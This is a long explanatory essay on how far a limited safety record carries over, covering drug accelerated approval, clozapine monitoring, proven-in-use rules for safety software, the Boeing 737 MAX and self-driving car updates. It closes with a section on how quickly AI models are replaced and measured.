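Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to approve a drug for a serious disease before anyone knows whether it helps patients live longer or better. Under this process, called accelerated approval, the agency relies on an early sign, such as how often tumours shrink, and the company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit. Europe has had a similar conditional authorisation since 2006, which companies must apply to renew every year.

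Drugs can be approved on limited evidence. In 2026, the FDA approved Tudriqev, used with an existing cancer drug, for some patients with advanced melanoma. The company, Replimune, had results from 91 patients, about 24% of whom responded to treatment, according to Asianet Newsable's *Replimune’s First Commercial Drug Arrives*. A side effect that none of 91 patients had could still affect up to 3.3% of users. Complete survival results are due in 2030.

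A regulator who approves a drug this way accepts more uncertainty on behalf of patients with a deadly cancer and no good treatment, because they have less to lose. The regulator has not learned that the drug is safer than others. It tolerates more uncertainty because of the disease, not because the drug is new.

Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) tracked the cancer uses that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, the FDA had converted 63% to full approval, 22% had lost approval and 15% were still waiting for a decision. Confirmatory trials had shown longer or better life for only 43% of the uses, and the FDA sometimes granted full approval based on another indirect measure instead.

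Companies were often slow to run confirmatory trials. BioSpace's *When Are Confirmatory Trials ‘Underway’?* cites a 2022 finding by the American broadcaster NPR that 42% of outstanding confirmatory studies had taken a year or more to begin or had not begun. One reason is that patients who can get a drug from their doctor have little incentive to join a trial in which they may be given something else. Another is that a company already selling the drug gains nothing from a quick negative result.

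An accelerated approval can last for years before the FDA withdraws it for lack of confirming evidence. In 2020, the FDA gave Zepzelca accelerated approval for patients with small cell lung cancer that had grown despite chemotherapy. *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) reports that the agency withdrew that approval on 30 September 2026 because a confirmatory trial had failed to show longer survival. Doctors can still prescribe Zepzelca with another drug as maintenance treatment, a use the FDA approved separately.

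Confirmatory trials can also uncover harm. According to IntuitionLabs, a software company that tracks drug approvals, Tazverik lost its cancer approvals in June 2026 after a safety problem emerged in its confirmatory trial. In another case, larger trials showed signs of harm before the drug reached the market. Merck and Daiichi Sankyo sought accelerated approval for a lung cancer drug that had shrunk tumours in 48% of patients in a phase 2 trial. Meanwhile, the FDA had paused the phase 3 programme for about a month because more patients than expected were dying of lung inflammation. The companies withdrew their application in September 2026 after the FDA told them their data did not meet the requirements, according to BioSpace's *Merck, Daiichi Sankyo retract accelerated approval request for lung cancer ADC*.

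Congress responded to the delays in late 2022. Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA* explains that some companies had not settled a trial protocol or enrolled any patients more than a year after approval. The FDA may now set conditions on these trials, require that they be under way before approval or by a fixed date afterwards, and use a faster procedure to withdraw approval. It published draft guidance on what counts as "under way" in January 2025, which was still a draft in May 2026. A trial is much less likely to stall if it has finished enrolling by the day of approval. The FDA may insist on full enrolment before approval, but it may also waive the requirement, for instance when a disease is so rare that recruiting patients is difficult, according to Akin's *FDA Announces Draft Guidance on Accelerated Approval* (2025).

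### Licences that widen in steps

Even with these conditions, a drug goes from a few hundred or a few thousand users to the whole eligible population on the day of approval. In *Adaptive licensing* (2012), Hans-Georg Eichler of the EMA and his colleagues objected to this jump. They argued that an experimental treatment does not become fully proven when it is licensed, and that regulators should expect to revise a licence as they learn. *Hurdles and delays in access to anti-cancer drugs in Europe* describes how a company would plan for these revisions from the start. The company would first sell the drug to a restricted group of patients, perhaps those with the greatest need, and the regulator would widen the licence after each round of evidence.

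A project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed the idea of a staged licence with regulators, companies, insurers and patients, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) ran a pilot from 2014 to 2016 under the name "adaptive pathways". Companies submitted 62 proposals, of which the agency chose 18 for detailed discussion. The pilot consisted of advice on how to develop the drugs, so it could not show whether patients fared better under a staged licence. The EMA then made the approach part of its ordinary scientific advice. It remains a way of planning evidence, and Europe has no separate licence that widens automatically.

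The economist Charles Manski proposed a more exact rule in *Adaptive Minimax-Regret Treatment Choice, With Application To Drug Approval* (2007). He suggested letting a company sell a limited amount of a new drug while long trials continue, and allowing more as the evidence improves. The rule requires only the best and worst outcomes that the evidence has not ruled out, not the probability of each outcome.

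Let O be the known death rate with the old drug, and let L and H be the lowest and highest rates that the new drug might have. If a share d of patients take the new drug and its rate is really H, the cost of having used it is d × (H − O). If its rate is really L, the cost of not having used it more is (1 − d) × (O − L). Manski calls such a cost regret. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, which gives

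d = (O − L) ÷ (H − L)

In the earlier example, an old product kills 10 users in a million and a new one kills either 1 or 30. The formula gives 9 ÷ 29, so 31% of users should get the new product. At worst, this split causes about 6 more deaths per million users than giving everyone the safer product, compared with 20 more if everyone switched and 9 more if nobody did. If trials then lowered the worst possible rate for the new product to 15, the share would rise to 64%, and if they lowered it to 10, everyone should get the new product.

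Nichols and Zeckhauser's method would give everyone the new product at once, because its average risk is only 3.9 in a million. Manski's rule gives a different result because it ignores the 90% and 10% probabilities. Ignoring them is sensible if they are guesses, but wasteful if they rest on good evidence.

The objections are mostly practical. A writer at Healthcare Economist argued that it would be hard to justify withholding a beneficial drug or selling a harmful one, that insurers might refuse to pay before full approval, and that Manski's longer trials would cost more. The first objection assumes we already know whether the drug is beneficial, but the rule is for cases in which we don't. Choosing who gets the limited supply is harder. A lottery would be fair and would produce good evidence, but doctors and patients may not accept it. Testing costs may also matter. In *Conditional and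 Lenient Drug Approvals*, Xu, Lopomo and colleagues modelled a regulator who does not know a company's testing costs, and found that partial approval can be the best policy for drugs with low expected effectiveness.

### Clozapine and its blood tests

Clozapine is the only drug the FDA has approved for treatment-resistant schizophrenia, but it can destroy neutrophils, white blood cells that fight infection. Doctors now use the term severe neutropenia for a near-total loss of these cells, which they used to call agranulocytosis. The first company to sell clozapine withdrew it in 1975 after 16 patients in Finland developed the condition. Seven of them died, according to a 1977 study that put the risk at about 2.6 cases per 100 patient-years of treatment without blood tests.

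In the trial that brought clozapine back, 30% of patients who had not responded to other drugs improved on it, compared with 4% on an older drug. The FDA approved it in 1989 on the condition that patients had their blood tested every week for as long as they took it. Pharmacies could not dispense more until they had the result.

*Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Clozapine Products* (Farchione, 2024), a set of FDA presentations, includes results from the early monitoring. Between February 1990 and April 1991, doctors found 73 cases, 2 of them fatal. About 0.8% of patients developed the condition within a year. Multiplying that rate by the share of cases that were fatal gives about 1 death per 4,600 patients in the first year. The Finnish figures imply more than 1 per 100, about 50 times as many. Part of the difference may be that the Finnish cases were an unusual cluster,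 and hospital care had since improved, but the tests also let doctors stop the drug before an infection took hold.

The FDA relaxed the schedule in steps as records accumulated. The table shows roughly how many tests a patient would have in the first five years.

| Schedule | Frequency | Tests in five years |
|---|---|---|
| US, 1989 | Weekly throughout | 260 |
| US, 1998 | Weekly for six months, then every two weeks | 143 |
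| US, 2005 | Weekly for six months, every two weeks for six more, then every four weeks | 91 |
| European Union, 2025 | Weekly for 18 weeks, monthly to the end of year one, every 12 weeks in year two, then yearly | 33 |

The reductions follow the timing of the risk. In a study of 6,488 American veterans, the rate of severe neutropenia was 9.6 per 1,000 patient-years in the first three months and 4.1 in the next three. After the first year, it was never above 1.9. But about a fifth of the confirmed cases came after more than two years of treatment.

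In *Clozapine-Associated Neutropenia among People on Clozapine in Japan*, Trott, Northwood and colleagues (2026) analysed 764,180 blood tests from 8,263 patients and found only two cases of agranulocytosis in 11,361 patient-years after the second year of treatment. With the Jeffreys prior, the estimated rate is between about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 2,000 a year. Even if 44% of patients with agranulocytosis died, as in Finland, the observed rate would mean about one death in 13,000 patient-years.

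This calculation may understate the deaths that would occur without tests, because Japanese doctors were still testing these patients, usually every two weeks, and may have stopped the drug in some before they developed agranulocytosis. A less severe fall in neutrophils occurred in about 1 in 600 patients a year. If every one of those cases had become agranulocytosis and 44% had been fatal, there would have been about one death in 1,400 patient-years. The true rate is probably well below that, but data collected while a precaution is in place can't show directly what would happen without it.

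The US had by then stopped enforcing much of its programme. In 2015, the FDA replaced the manufacturers' six registries with one, which soon had technical problems. In 2016, the manufacturers estimated that if pharmacies required a current blood test in the system, 52% of patients would not get their medicine. The FDA let pharmacies dispense without one, and by October 2024 it was enforcing none of the programme's six main requirements. Of the courses of treatment begun in 2020 or 2021, 22% had no recorded neutrophil test in the first six months.

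Neither the FDA nor the manufacturers could determine how much the programme had reduced the danger. The agency had a better idea of how much it limited access to treatment. About 148,000 Americans filled a prescription for clozapine in 2023, while at least 814,000 had treatment-resistant schizophrenia. The manufacturers' data suggested that the programme could have withheld or delayed treatment for more than 45,000 patients a year, according to a correction to the FDA's briefing papers. Clozapine also reduced suicidal behaviour, so going without it carried risks too.

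In November 2024, FDA advisers decided, in separate votes of 14 to 1, that doctors and pharmacies did not need to record test results through the clozapine programme and that its compulsory training was unnecessary. The member who voted to keep the records wanted them for the first 18 weeks, when the risk is highest, according to FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Drug Safety and Risk Management Advisory Committee* (2024). In a national survey reported in *Physician Experiences With and Perspectives on Clozapine Prescribing*, two-thirds of the prescribers who replied thought that the programme's good features outweighed the bad. The survey could not reach doctors who had avoided prescribing clozapine because of the paperwork.

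In February 2025 the FDA stopped expecting anyone to take part in the clozapine programme, and it formally ended the programme on 13 June. Its notice, FDA (2025), cited a literature review, the agency's database of reported side effects and studies covering 20 years of use. The FDA concluded that doctors now understand the risk and have better guidance than in 1989, not that clozapine had become safer. It found that the risk is highest in the first months and never reaches zero. Doctors should still test patients on the 2005 schedule, although pharmacies no longer check that they do.

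European regulators, unlike the American ones, kept the tests as a condition of treatment but required fewer of them. They based this on evidence that the risk falls with time, whereas the American change relies on doctors' habits. The evidence came from a study of new users in five countries and from large cohorts elsewhere. AIFA's *Clozapine* (2025), a letter to doctors from the manufacturers that Italy's medicines agency published, reports that in Australia and New Zealand the weekly rate of serious neutropenia leading patients to stop the drug fell from 0.128% at its peak to 0.001% after two years.

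### Controls on cell therapies

The FDA lifted precautions on six CAR T cell therapies in the same month that it lifted those on clozapine. In CAR T therapy, a laboratory modifies a patient's own immune cells to attack a blood cancer, and doctors return the cells to the body. The treatment can cause a dangerous immune reaction, similar to the one in the TGN1412 trial, or damage the nervous system. From the first approval in 2017, only specially certified hospitals could give it, and they had to keep tocilizumab, which treats the immune reaction, immediately available.

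On 26 June 2025, the FDA removed both requirements. It also shortened the time patients should stay near a treatment centre from four weeks to two, and the driving ban from eight weeks to two. FDA (2025) relied on established guidelines, doctors' long experience with the whole group of therapies, and reports of the two side effects that had "remained stable". This evidence is weaker than the clozapine cohorts because the notice gives no rates or patient numbers. The change also had organised support from the American Society for Transplantation and Cellular Therapy, which had brought together more than 70 clinicians, regulators and manufacturers in 2023 to review the controls, according to ASTCT's *Advocacy Alert* (2025).

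The agency still requires manufacturers to follow patients for 15 years to look for new cancers, since eight years of use cannot reveal what happens after fifteen. Two weeks after the American announcement, European regulators adopted new warnings about a rare viral brain disease in patients who had received one of the therapies, Kymriah, after other drugs that suppress the immune system, and some of those patients had died. Certified hospitals with tocilizumab would not have prevented those deaths, but the timing shows that doctors can know a treatment's early dangers well while still discovering its late ones.

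### Harm that emerges after approval

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) covers 222 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 71 of them (32%) had a significant safety problem, meaning a withdrawal for safety reasons (only three drugs), a new boxed warning (the FDA's strongest) or a public safety alert. The first problem typically emerged 4.2 years after approval. Drugs with accelerated approval had problems at about twice the rate of the others.

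*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, published in 2026, examined 52 cancer drugs approved between 2011 and 2020. Of these, 36 (69%) later had a safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. This is much higher than the 32% that Downing and colleagues found, but most of the actions were routine additions to label warnings, which they did not count. Under their narrower definition, at most 12 of the 52 drugs (23%) would qualify, over a shorter follow-up.

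Regulators can also act on a safety problem only if someone has looked for it. Of the drugs that had earned full approval, 79% had a safety action, compared with 55% of those withdrawn from the market. The difference could be chance, or perhaps doctors used the successful drugs more and researchers studied them longer. Routine monitoring does not always reveal much. In Korea, where companies had to run studies after launch, none of 22 such studies that measured effectiveness found a result significantly different from those of the earlier trials, according to *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea*.

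The original evidence for a drug is sometimes in doubt. The FDA approved Tavneos for a rare disease of the blood vessels in 2021 and proposed withdrawing it in April 2026, after linking it to eight deaths. UA.News' *FDA proposes withdrawing Tavneos approval in the US* reports that the agency believes staff at the drug's developer reassessed some patients' results after learning who had received the drug. Amgen, which later bought the developer, says the reassessment corrected a few errors and the drug should stay on sale. Bishop and colleagues' doubt term represents this kind of hidden mistake in a safety case, and a larger trial by the same people might not have exposed it.

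Except for cell therapies, which laboratories make separately from each patient's cells, a drug is the same molecule when it receives a new warning as when it was approved. The warning reflects new knowledge of a side effect the drug always had. The FDA could therefore consider cases from 1990 and 2023 together when it reviewed clozapine, even though eight companies now sell generic versions. Analysts have to allow for possible changes in patients, doses and quality of care, but every patient who ever took the drug adds to the same record.

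## Whether a safety record carries over to a changed system

The FDA could combine clozapine cases from 1990 and 2023 because the drug had stayed the same. But most engineered systems change. Manufacturers fit new engines to old airframes, plant owners replace ageing control computers, and developers rewrite software. After each change, a regulator has to decide how much of the earlier operating history still counts. Carry-over means using one system's safety record as evidence about a changed version or a successor.

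Carrying over a good safety record in full can hide a dangerous change. But if none of the record carries over, every change resets the count of failure-free use to zero, so a system that changes often may never build up enough history to justify looser limits.

### Credit only for an identical system

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems in industry, such as a controller that closes a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. It grades these systems by safety integrity level, or SIL. For a system that works continuously, SIL 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and SIL 4 requires fewer than one in 100 million.

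Engineers can use a component that was not developed to IEC 61508 if they show that it is "proven in use". *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) describes this condition as strict, requiring past use of an identical system under identical conditions. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) is a little looser and requires evidence that the application is "clearly comparable". Users must also have recorded the hours in service, each revision of the device's built-in software, and which failures were dangerous. For software, the IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016) allows proven-in-use claims only at SIL 1 and SIL 2.

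Schäbe and Braband give a statistical reason for this strictness in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015). A software fault stays dormant until some input triggers it. If a system has many rarely triggered faults and its inputs arrive at random, failures occur at a roughly constant rate, as the rule of three assumes. The rate stays constant only while the software and the mix of inputs stay the same. Schäbe and Braband therefore conclude, like Littlewood, that a component is usually a different one after a bug fix.

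A SIL 1 claim requires 300,000 hours of use without a dangerous failure, based on the rule of three and a limit of one such failure in 100,000 hours. The same rule gives 300 million hours for SIL 4. Some standards call for much less. The European railway standard EN 50129 recommends a million hours of operation for its top two levels, along with two years of experience and a safety analysis. A million hours without a dangerous failure would show only that such failures occur less than about once in 330,000 hours, which is 30 times the rate IEC 61508 allows for SIL 3.

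Schäbe and Braband use the Ariane rockets as an example of a record that failed to carry over. Ariane 4's navigation unit worked on all 116 of the rocket's flights between 1988 and 2003. Engineers reused the unit in Ariane 5, which first flew in 1996, and cut back on testing because of the unit's record up to then. Ariane 5's path had greater horizontal acceleration, and on that first flight the software failed while converting a value that had never been so large on Ariane 4. The main and backup computers both crashed because they ran the same program. Even under unchanged conditions, 116 flights without a failure would only have put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at 2.6% per flight.

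The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. One of its faults had been there from the start but appeared only when an operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds. Operators could type that fast only after practice. The conditions behind a safety record can therefore change without anyone deciding to change them.

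Salako and colleagues accept that any change breaks the statistical argument, since past use is no longer a sample of the process the engineer wants to predict. But they think a complete ban on carrying over the record is too harsh. A small change can make a system much less reliable, but it rarely does. Discarding the old record is the greatest loss for systems that must be extremely safe, because direct evidence about them is always too scarce.

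### Credit for a similar system

Other rules accept a judgment that the new system is similar enough. Under the FDA's 510(k) process, a company can sell a new medical device after showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. French railway law requires a change to leave safety "globally at least equivalent". Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, found that practitioners in several industries relied on such ideas but that nobody had stated them mathematically.

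Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) write in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* that assessors usually reuse the old record in full if they accept that the new case is similar, and discard it if they don't. This practice doesn't specify how sure assessors have to be that the cases are similar, or how much any remaining doubt should weaken the final claim.

Analysts in the nuclear industry have tried treating similar systems as a family whose failure rates vary around a common pattern, and using the records of older systems to estimate how often a new one will fail. Littlewood and colleagues see two problems with using this method for software. The analyst has to supply a complete prior distribution for the family, and apparently similar control systems in different industries may differ in important ways.

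### The no-worse-than claim

Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao proposed a way to give an old record partial credit. Let X_A be the unknown failure rate of the old system and X_B that of the new one. The assessor states a probability φ that the new system fails no more often than the old:

P(X_B ≤ X_A) = φ

If φ is 0.9, the assessor thinks there is a 90% chance that the change did no harm. φ does not measure how much better the new system might be, or how bad it is if the change did harm. The method then applies conservative Bayesian inference, the worst-case reasoning described earlier.

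The simplest case is an old system whose failure rate is known exactly to be p_A. In the worst case, a new system that is no worse is exactly as bad as the old one, and a new system that is worse fails every time. The expected failure rate of the new system is then at most

φ × p_A + (1 − φ) × 1

With an old rate of one in 1,000 and φ = 0.9, the expected rate is 0.1009. Doubt about the change has raised it about a hundredfold, just as doubt about a safety case did in Bishop and colleagues' airliner example.

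Most of this penalty disappears quickly as the new system is used. The next table gives the new system's worst-case expected failure rates when the assessor is 99% sure that the old system's rate is below one in 1,000. The rates are calculated with the formulas of Littlewood and colleagues.

| Failure-free uses of the new system | φ = 0.9 | φ = 0.99 | φ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.021 | 0.011 |
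| 10 | 0.0051 | 0.0017 | 0.0014 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.00101 | 0.00100 |
| 10,000 | 0.00100 | 0.00100 | 0.00100 |

After 1,000 uses, the value of φ hardly matters. But as in the earlier calculations, the estimate cannot fall below a certain value, here one in 1,000, because the old system might have been exactly that bad and the new one no better. As before, the remedy is to allow some probability that the old system had no faults at all. If that probability is 50% and φ is 0.9, the estimate falls to about one in 27,000 after 10,000 clean uses.

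Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using the old system's range of likely failure rates as the starting point for the new one, even when an assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. This shortcut looks cautious but is optimistic, because a replacement for a terrible system may be better and still be mediocre, and a mediocre system can pass many tests that would soon expose a terrible one. In one of their examples, the old system's expected failure rate is about one in 1,000. After 100,000 uses of the new system without a failure, the shortcut gives an expected rate of about one in 112,000, but the worst case is one in 38,000.

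### Evidence that a change did no harm

The value of φ has to come from evidence other than the old record. This table lists the main kinds that Salako and colleagues discuss.

| Evidence | Why the new system should be no worse | How it could still be worse |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers fixed known defects | Those defects no longer cause failures | The repair introduced a new fault |
| Engineers added an independent safeguard | It stops some failures and should cause none | The safeguard interferes with the rest of the system |
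| Developers used a better process | Such processes usually leave fewer faults | This product is an unusually bad result, or the old one was unusually good |
| The new conditions are easier | Fewer of the demands cause trouble | Engineers misjudged which demands are hard |

An added safeguard usually justifies the highest φ, because its effect does not depend on how good the old system was. A better process supports a weaker claim, because that claim describes what tends to happen across many products. Salako and colleagues found that the choice of claim can substantially change the amount of new testing needed, and they warn assessors against choosing the version that gives the most favourable answer.

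Ideally, the probability that a change has not made a system worse would come from history, such as the share of past bug fixes that made a program less reliable. In 2020, Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had put a number on this belief. For bug fixes they suggested 0.5 as a cautious choice, since repairs help more often than they harm. That figure is too low to be very useful in the calculation that follows.

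### One car in winter and summer

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues apply the method to a self-driving car that has run through the winter in one city and will now run there in summer. Adverse scenarios, such as rain combined with darkness, make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving. If the car fails at rate a in adverse scenarios and at a lower rate b in all others, its overall rate is 0.14a + 0.86b in winter and 0.09a + 0.91b in summer, which is lower by 0.05 × (a − b). They therefore set φ, the probability that summer is no more dangerous than winter, at 0.9. The remaining 10% covers the chance that summer is more dangerous, for instance because there are more cyclists.

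The assessor is also 80% confident, for each season, that the car fails in no more than one scenario in 10,000. The aim is to show that the summer failure rate is at most one in 1,000. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter record, the reported worst-case confidence in that claim is 0.844. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to about 0.899, where it levels off. By the paper's estimate, those 1,000 winter scenarios count for about as much as 120 summer ones.

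The confidence figures are higher than these assumptions allow. A worst-case confidence figure cannot exceed the figure for any set of starting beliefs that fits the assumptions, and the beliefs in the next table fit all of them. These beliefs follow the pattern that Salako and colleagues proved to be the worst case for this kind of claim.

| Possibility | Starting probability | Chance of 1,000 clean winter scenarios | Chance of 200 clean summer scenarios | Product |
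|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe in both seasons (rate 1 in 10,000) | 0.7 | 0.905 | 0.980 | 0.621 |
| Perfect in winter, dangerous in summer (just over 1 in 1,000) | 0.1 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.082 |
| Dangerous in both seasons (just over 1 in 1,000) | 0.1 | 0.368 | 0.819 | 0.030 |
| Fails every time in winter, safe in summer | 0.1 | 0 | 0.980 | 0 |

The products add up to 0.733, so the probability that the car is safe in summer is 0.621 ÷ 0.733, or 0.85. With no winter record, the same beliefs give 0.83. The exchange rate changes less, since on these beliefs the 1,000 winter scenarios are worth about 160 summer ones, not far from 120.

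The table also shows why a winter record can't prove the car safe in summer. Clean winter driving makes it less likely that the car is dangerous in both seasons. It provides no evidence against the car being dangerous only in summer, because such a car would also be expected to have a clean winter. Even if the winter record removed every other doubt, confidence would stop at about 0.89. Only summer driving or a better argument for φ can raise it further.

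If φ, the assessor's confidence that summer is no worse than winter, were 0.8 or lower, the winter record would add nothing. The assessor already has 80% confidence in the summer rate, so all the remaining doubt could come from the possibility that summer is worse than winter. A no-worse-than claim is useful only when the assessor is more confident in it than in the new system's safety.

A very long record from before a change can even reduce confidence in safety after it. In an example from Salako and colleagues, a company has tested a self-driving car in one city and wants to move it to another. For each city, the company is 90% confident that the car's fatality rate is at most one per 10 billion miles. It is also 95% confident that the second city is no more dangerous than the first. It needs 95% confidence that the rate in the second city is below one per 100 million miles. The table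 applies their formula, assuming no fatalities.

| Miles in the first city | Miles needed in the second city |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75.5 million |
| 75.5 million | 51 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |

The last figure is higher than the first because the assessor's statements allow an odd worst case. After 10 billion clean miles, the car is probably close to perfect in the first city, but the assessor could still believe that a car so good in one city must be slightly too dangerous in the other. Salako and colleagues expect readers to reject this belief, and they advise an assessor who encounters it to look for evidence left out of the original statements. For example, the assessor may have grounds for saying that a car that does extremely well in one city will probably do well in another.

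In both examples, the conditions change and the car stays the same. Weather records can show that summer has fewer adverse scenarios, but there is no equivalent measurement for a software update. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the car itself for future work.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Under the Changed Product Rule, when a manufacturer changes an approved airliner, American regulators need to reassess only the changed parts and any parts that the change affects. This amounts to full carry-over for any part they judge unaffected. The manufacturer can also keep using older versions of some safety requirements, for instance where the latest version would add little safety or be impractical.

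The FAA approved the 737 MAX in March 2017 as a modified version of the 737 NG. Some of the requirements it had to meet dated from the first 737's certification in 1967. The MAX had new engines, structural changes to carry them, new wingtips, electronically controlled spoilers and new flight-control software called MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that Boeing designed MCAS for sharp turns at high speed and then modified it to counter the aircraft's tendency to pitch up at low speed, which made a relatively benign system much more aggressive.

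Two of the aircraft crashed shortly after take-off, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. DW reported that investigators suspected MCAS had pushed the noses down because a single faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the aircraft were about to stall. FAA (2022) identifies several safety issues, including the use of one sensor, repeated MCAS commands and the extent of the software's control over the aircraft's trim.

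The panel found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the Changed Product Rule, and that the process worked for separate changes but did not adequately address how changes add up, how new systems interact with old ones, or how pilots respond. Boeing did not evaluate MCAS as "a complete and integrated function" in the documents it submitted, Reuters reported. The panel also wanted the FAA to reconsider its long-held standards for how quickly pilots recognise and react to a failure, because one failure in a complex aircraft can set off several alarms at once.

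The 737 NG's safety record did not predict the crashes of its successor, the MAX. The NG, introduced in the late 1990s, had no hull losses in Boeing's figures up to 2004, but the MAX had its second fatal crash just over two years after its approval. The panel put the worldwide average at one fatal crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights, or two per 5 to 6 million. To match that average, the MAX would have needed 7,000 to 8,000 flights a day from the day of its approval, far more than a new type can manage while the first aircraft are still being delivered.

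An assessor in 2017 could have defended a fairly high φ in the no-worse-than claim for the MAX, since newer versions of an airliner usually have lower accident rates than older ones. But flights by the 737 NG gave no information about MCAS, which the NG did not have, just as winter driving gives none about a car that is dangerous only in summer. More NG flights would have made everyone surer about the shared parts of the aircraft without reducing the doubt about the new software.

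In November 2018, after the first crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual for handling runaway stabiliser trim. It let the MAX keep flying and grounded it only after the second crash, four months later. A regulator who had stopped counting the predecessor's safety record after the first crash would have been judging a new aircraft with a short operating history and one crash.

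The panel recommended that regulators evaluate how every change affects the whole aircraft, including its pilots and maintenance crews. It also recommended that they set criteria for deciding when a design is so old that a modified version needs a new type certificate. In judging whether a safety record carries over, regulators would then focus less on whether each part has changed and more on whether the unchanged parts still work under the same conditions.

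### Software updates in self-driving cars

Developers of self-driving cars face this problem much more often than aircraft manufacturers do, because they update the software during testing and operation. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict position that road testing supports a reliability claim only for the software version that was tested. A statistical model could in principle link an old version to a new one, but according to the paper this is likely to be infeasible for machine-learning components, because engineers cannot explain how those components make decisions well enough to tell what an update has left unchanged.

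This objection also undermines the approach behind the Changed Product Rule, which depends on dividing a system into affected and unaffected parts. An engineer who replaces a pump can usually list what the pump touches. But retraining a single neural network that turns camera images into driving commands may change its behaviour in any situation, including ones where the old version drove well.

More recent proposals focus on checking each update. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) uses the example of the British company Wayve's driving system, which relies on a single learned model of this kind. The framework calls for analyzing how each update affects safety, then monitoring the system after release. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) extends the idea to AI systems generally and compares each version with the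 one before it. Both checks are ways to find evidence for φ, and neither relies on the old record alone to prove the new version safe.

Adding up a fleet's miles across all its software versions is equivalent to setting φ to 1 for every update. Small doubts about each update accumulate quickly. If an assessor is 95% sure that each update does no harm, and the doubts are independent, the probability that no update has made the car worse is 90% after two updates, 86% after three and 66% after eight.

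In the example of the two cities, the company was already 90% confident in the car before counting the earlier miles. If it had the same confidence in each software version, the first version's miles would not help after the third update, since the worst-case method counts earlier miles only when φ is above 90%. This result is pessimistic, because a later update may more than repair the harm an earlier one did. Still, it shows why a million miles driven by last year's software should count for less than a million driven by the current version.

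Developers can preserve part of a safety record by keeping some parts of the system fixed. For example, the simple safety monitor that Bishop and colleagues suggested can keep its own record while the driving software changes. That record carries over only if conditions remain comparable. If a new version of the driving software drives faster or closer to other cars, the monitor will encounter situations that its record does not cover.

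Partial credit also requires detailed records. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, recommend recording the software version, driving conditions and inputs for every decision a safety monitor makes. Analysts can then select a narrow slice of the record, such as one version on dry city streets by day at 10 to 15 metres per second. In their illustration, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions in such a slice and gets four wrong, two of them false alarms and two missed dangers.

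A log that recorded only total mistakes could hide an increase in missed dangers. Suppose a monitor raised two false alarms and missed two dangers in 50,000 decisions. If an update removed both false alarms but doubled the missed dangers to four, the total would stay the same. Salako and Muhammad found that such coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when analysts try to use it conservatively.

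## What experience survives when AI models are replaced

AI companies replace a model with a newly trained one within months or weeks. This may leave too little time to learn about each model, and the new model may be able to cause harm that the old one could not. But a popular model gets very heavy use in its first days, and some of what a company learns about safeguards for one model applies to the next.

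### How quickly models change

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 tests into one index of language models' abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models led the index, for a median of about seven weeks.

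This count overstates how much changes at each step. Epoch AI counts any increase in the score as a new leader, even if the gap is within the margin of error. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* notes that the lead now changes more often but with smaller gains. A model also usually stays in use after losing first place, and the new leader often comes from another company. The time between one company's own versions matters more for carrying over experience. According to Epoch AI's data, Anthropic released four versions of Claude Opus between November 2025 and May 2026, six to ten weeks apart.

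METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about one hour. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR's tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons at that point, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

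METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and concluded that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week and the doubling time at 3.6 months. OpenAI had launched a successor on 17 November, three days before METR published, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

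METR takes at least one to two weeks to measure a model, which is up to two-sevenths of the median time a model stays at the top. METR also skips some releases. When it added Mythos Preview in May, it had no time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

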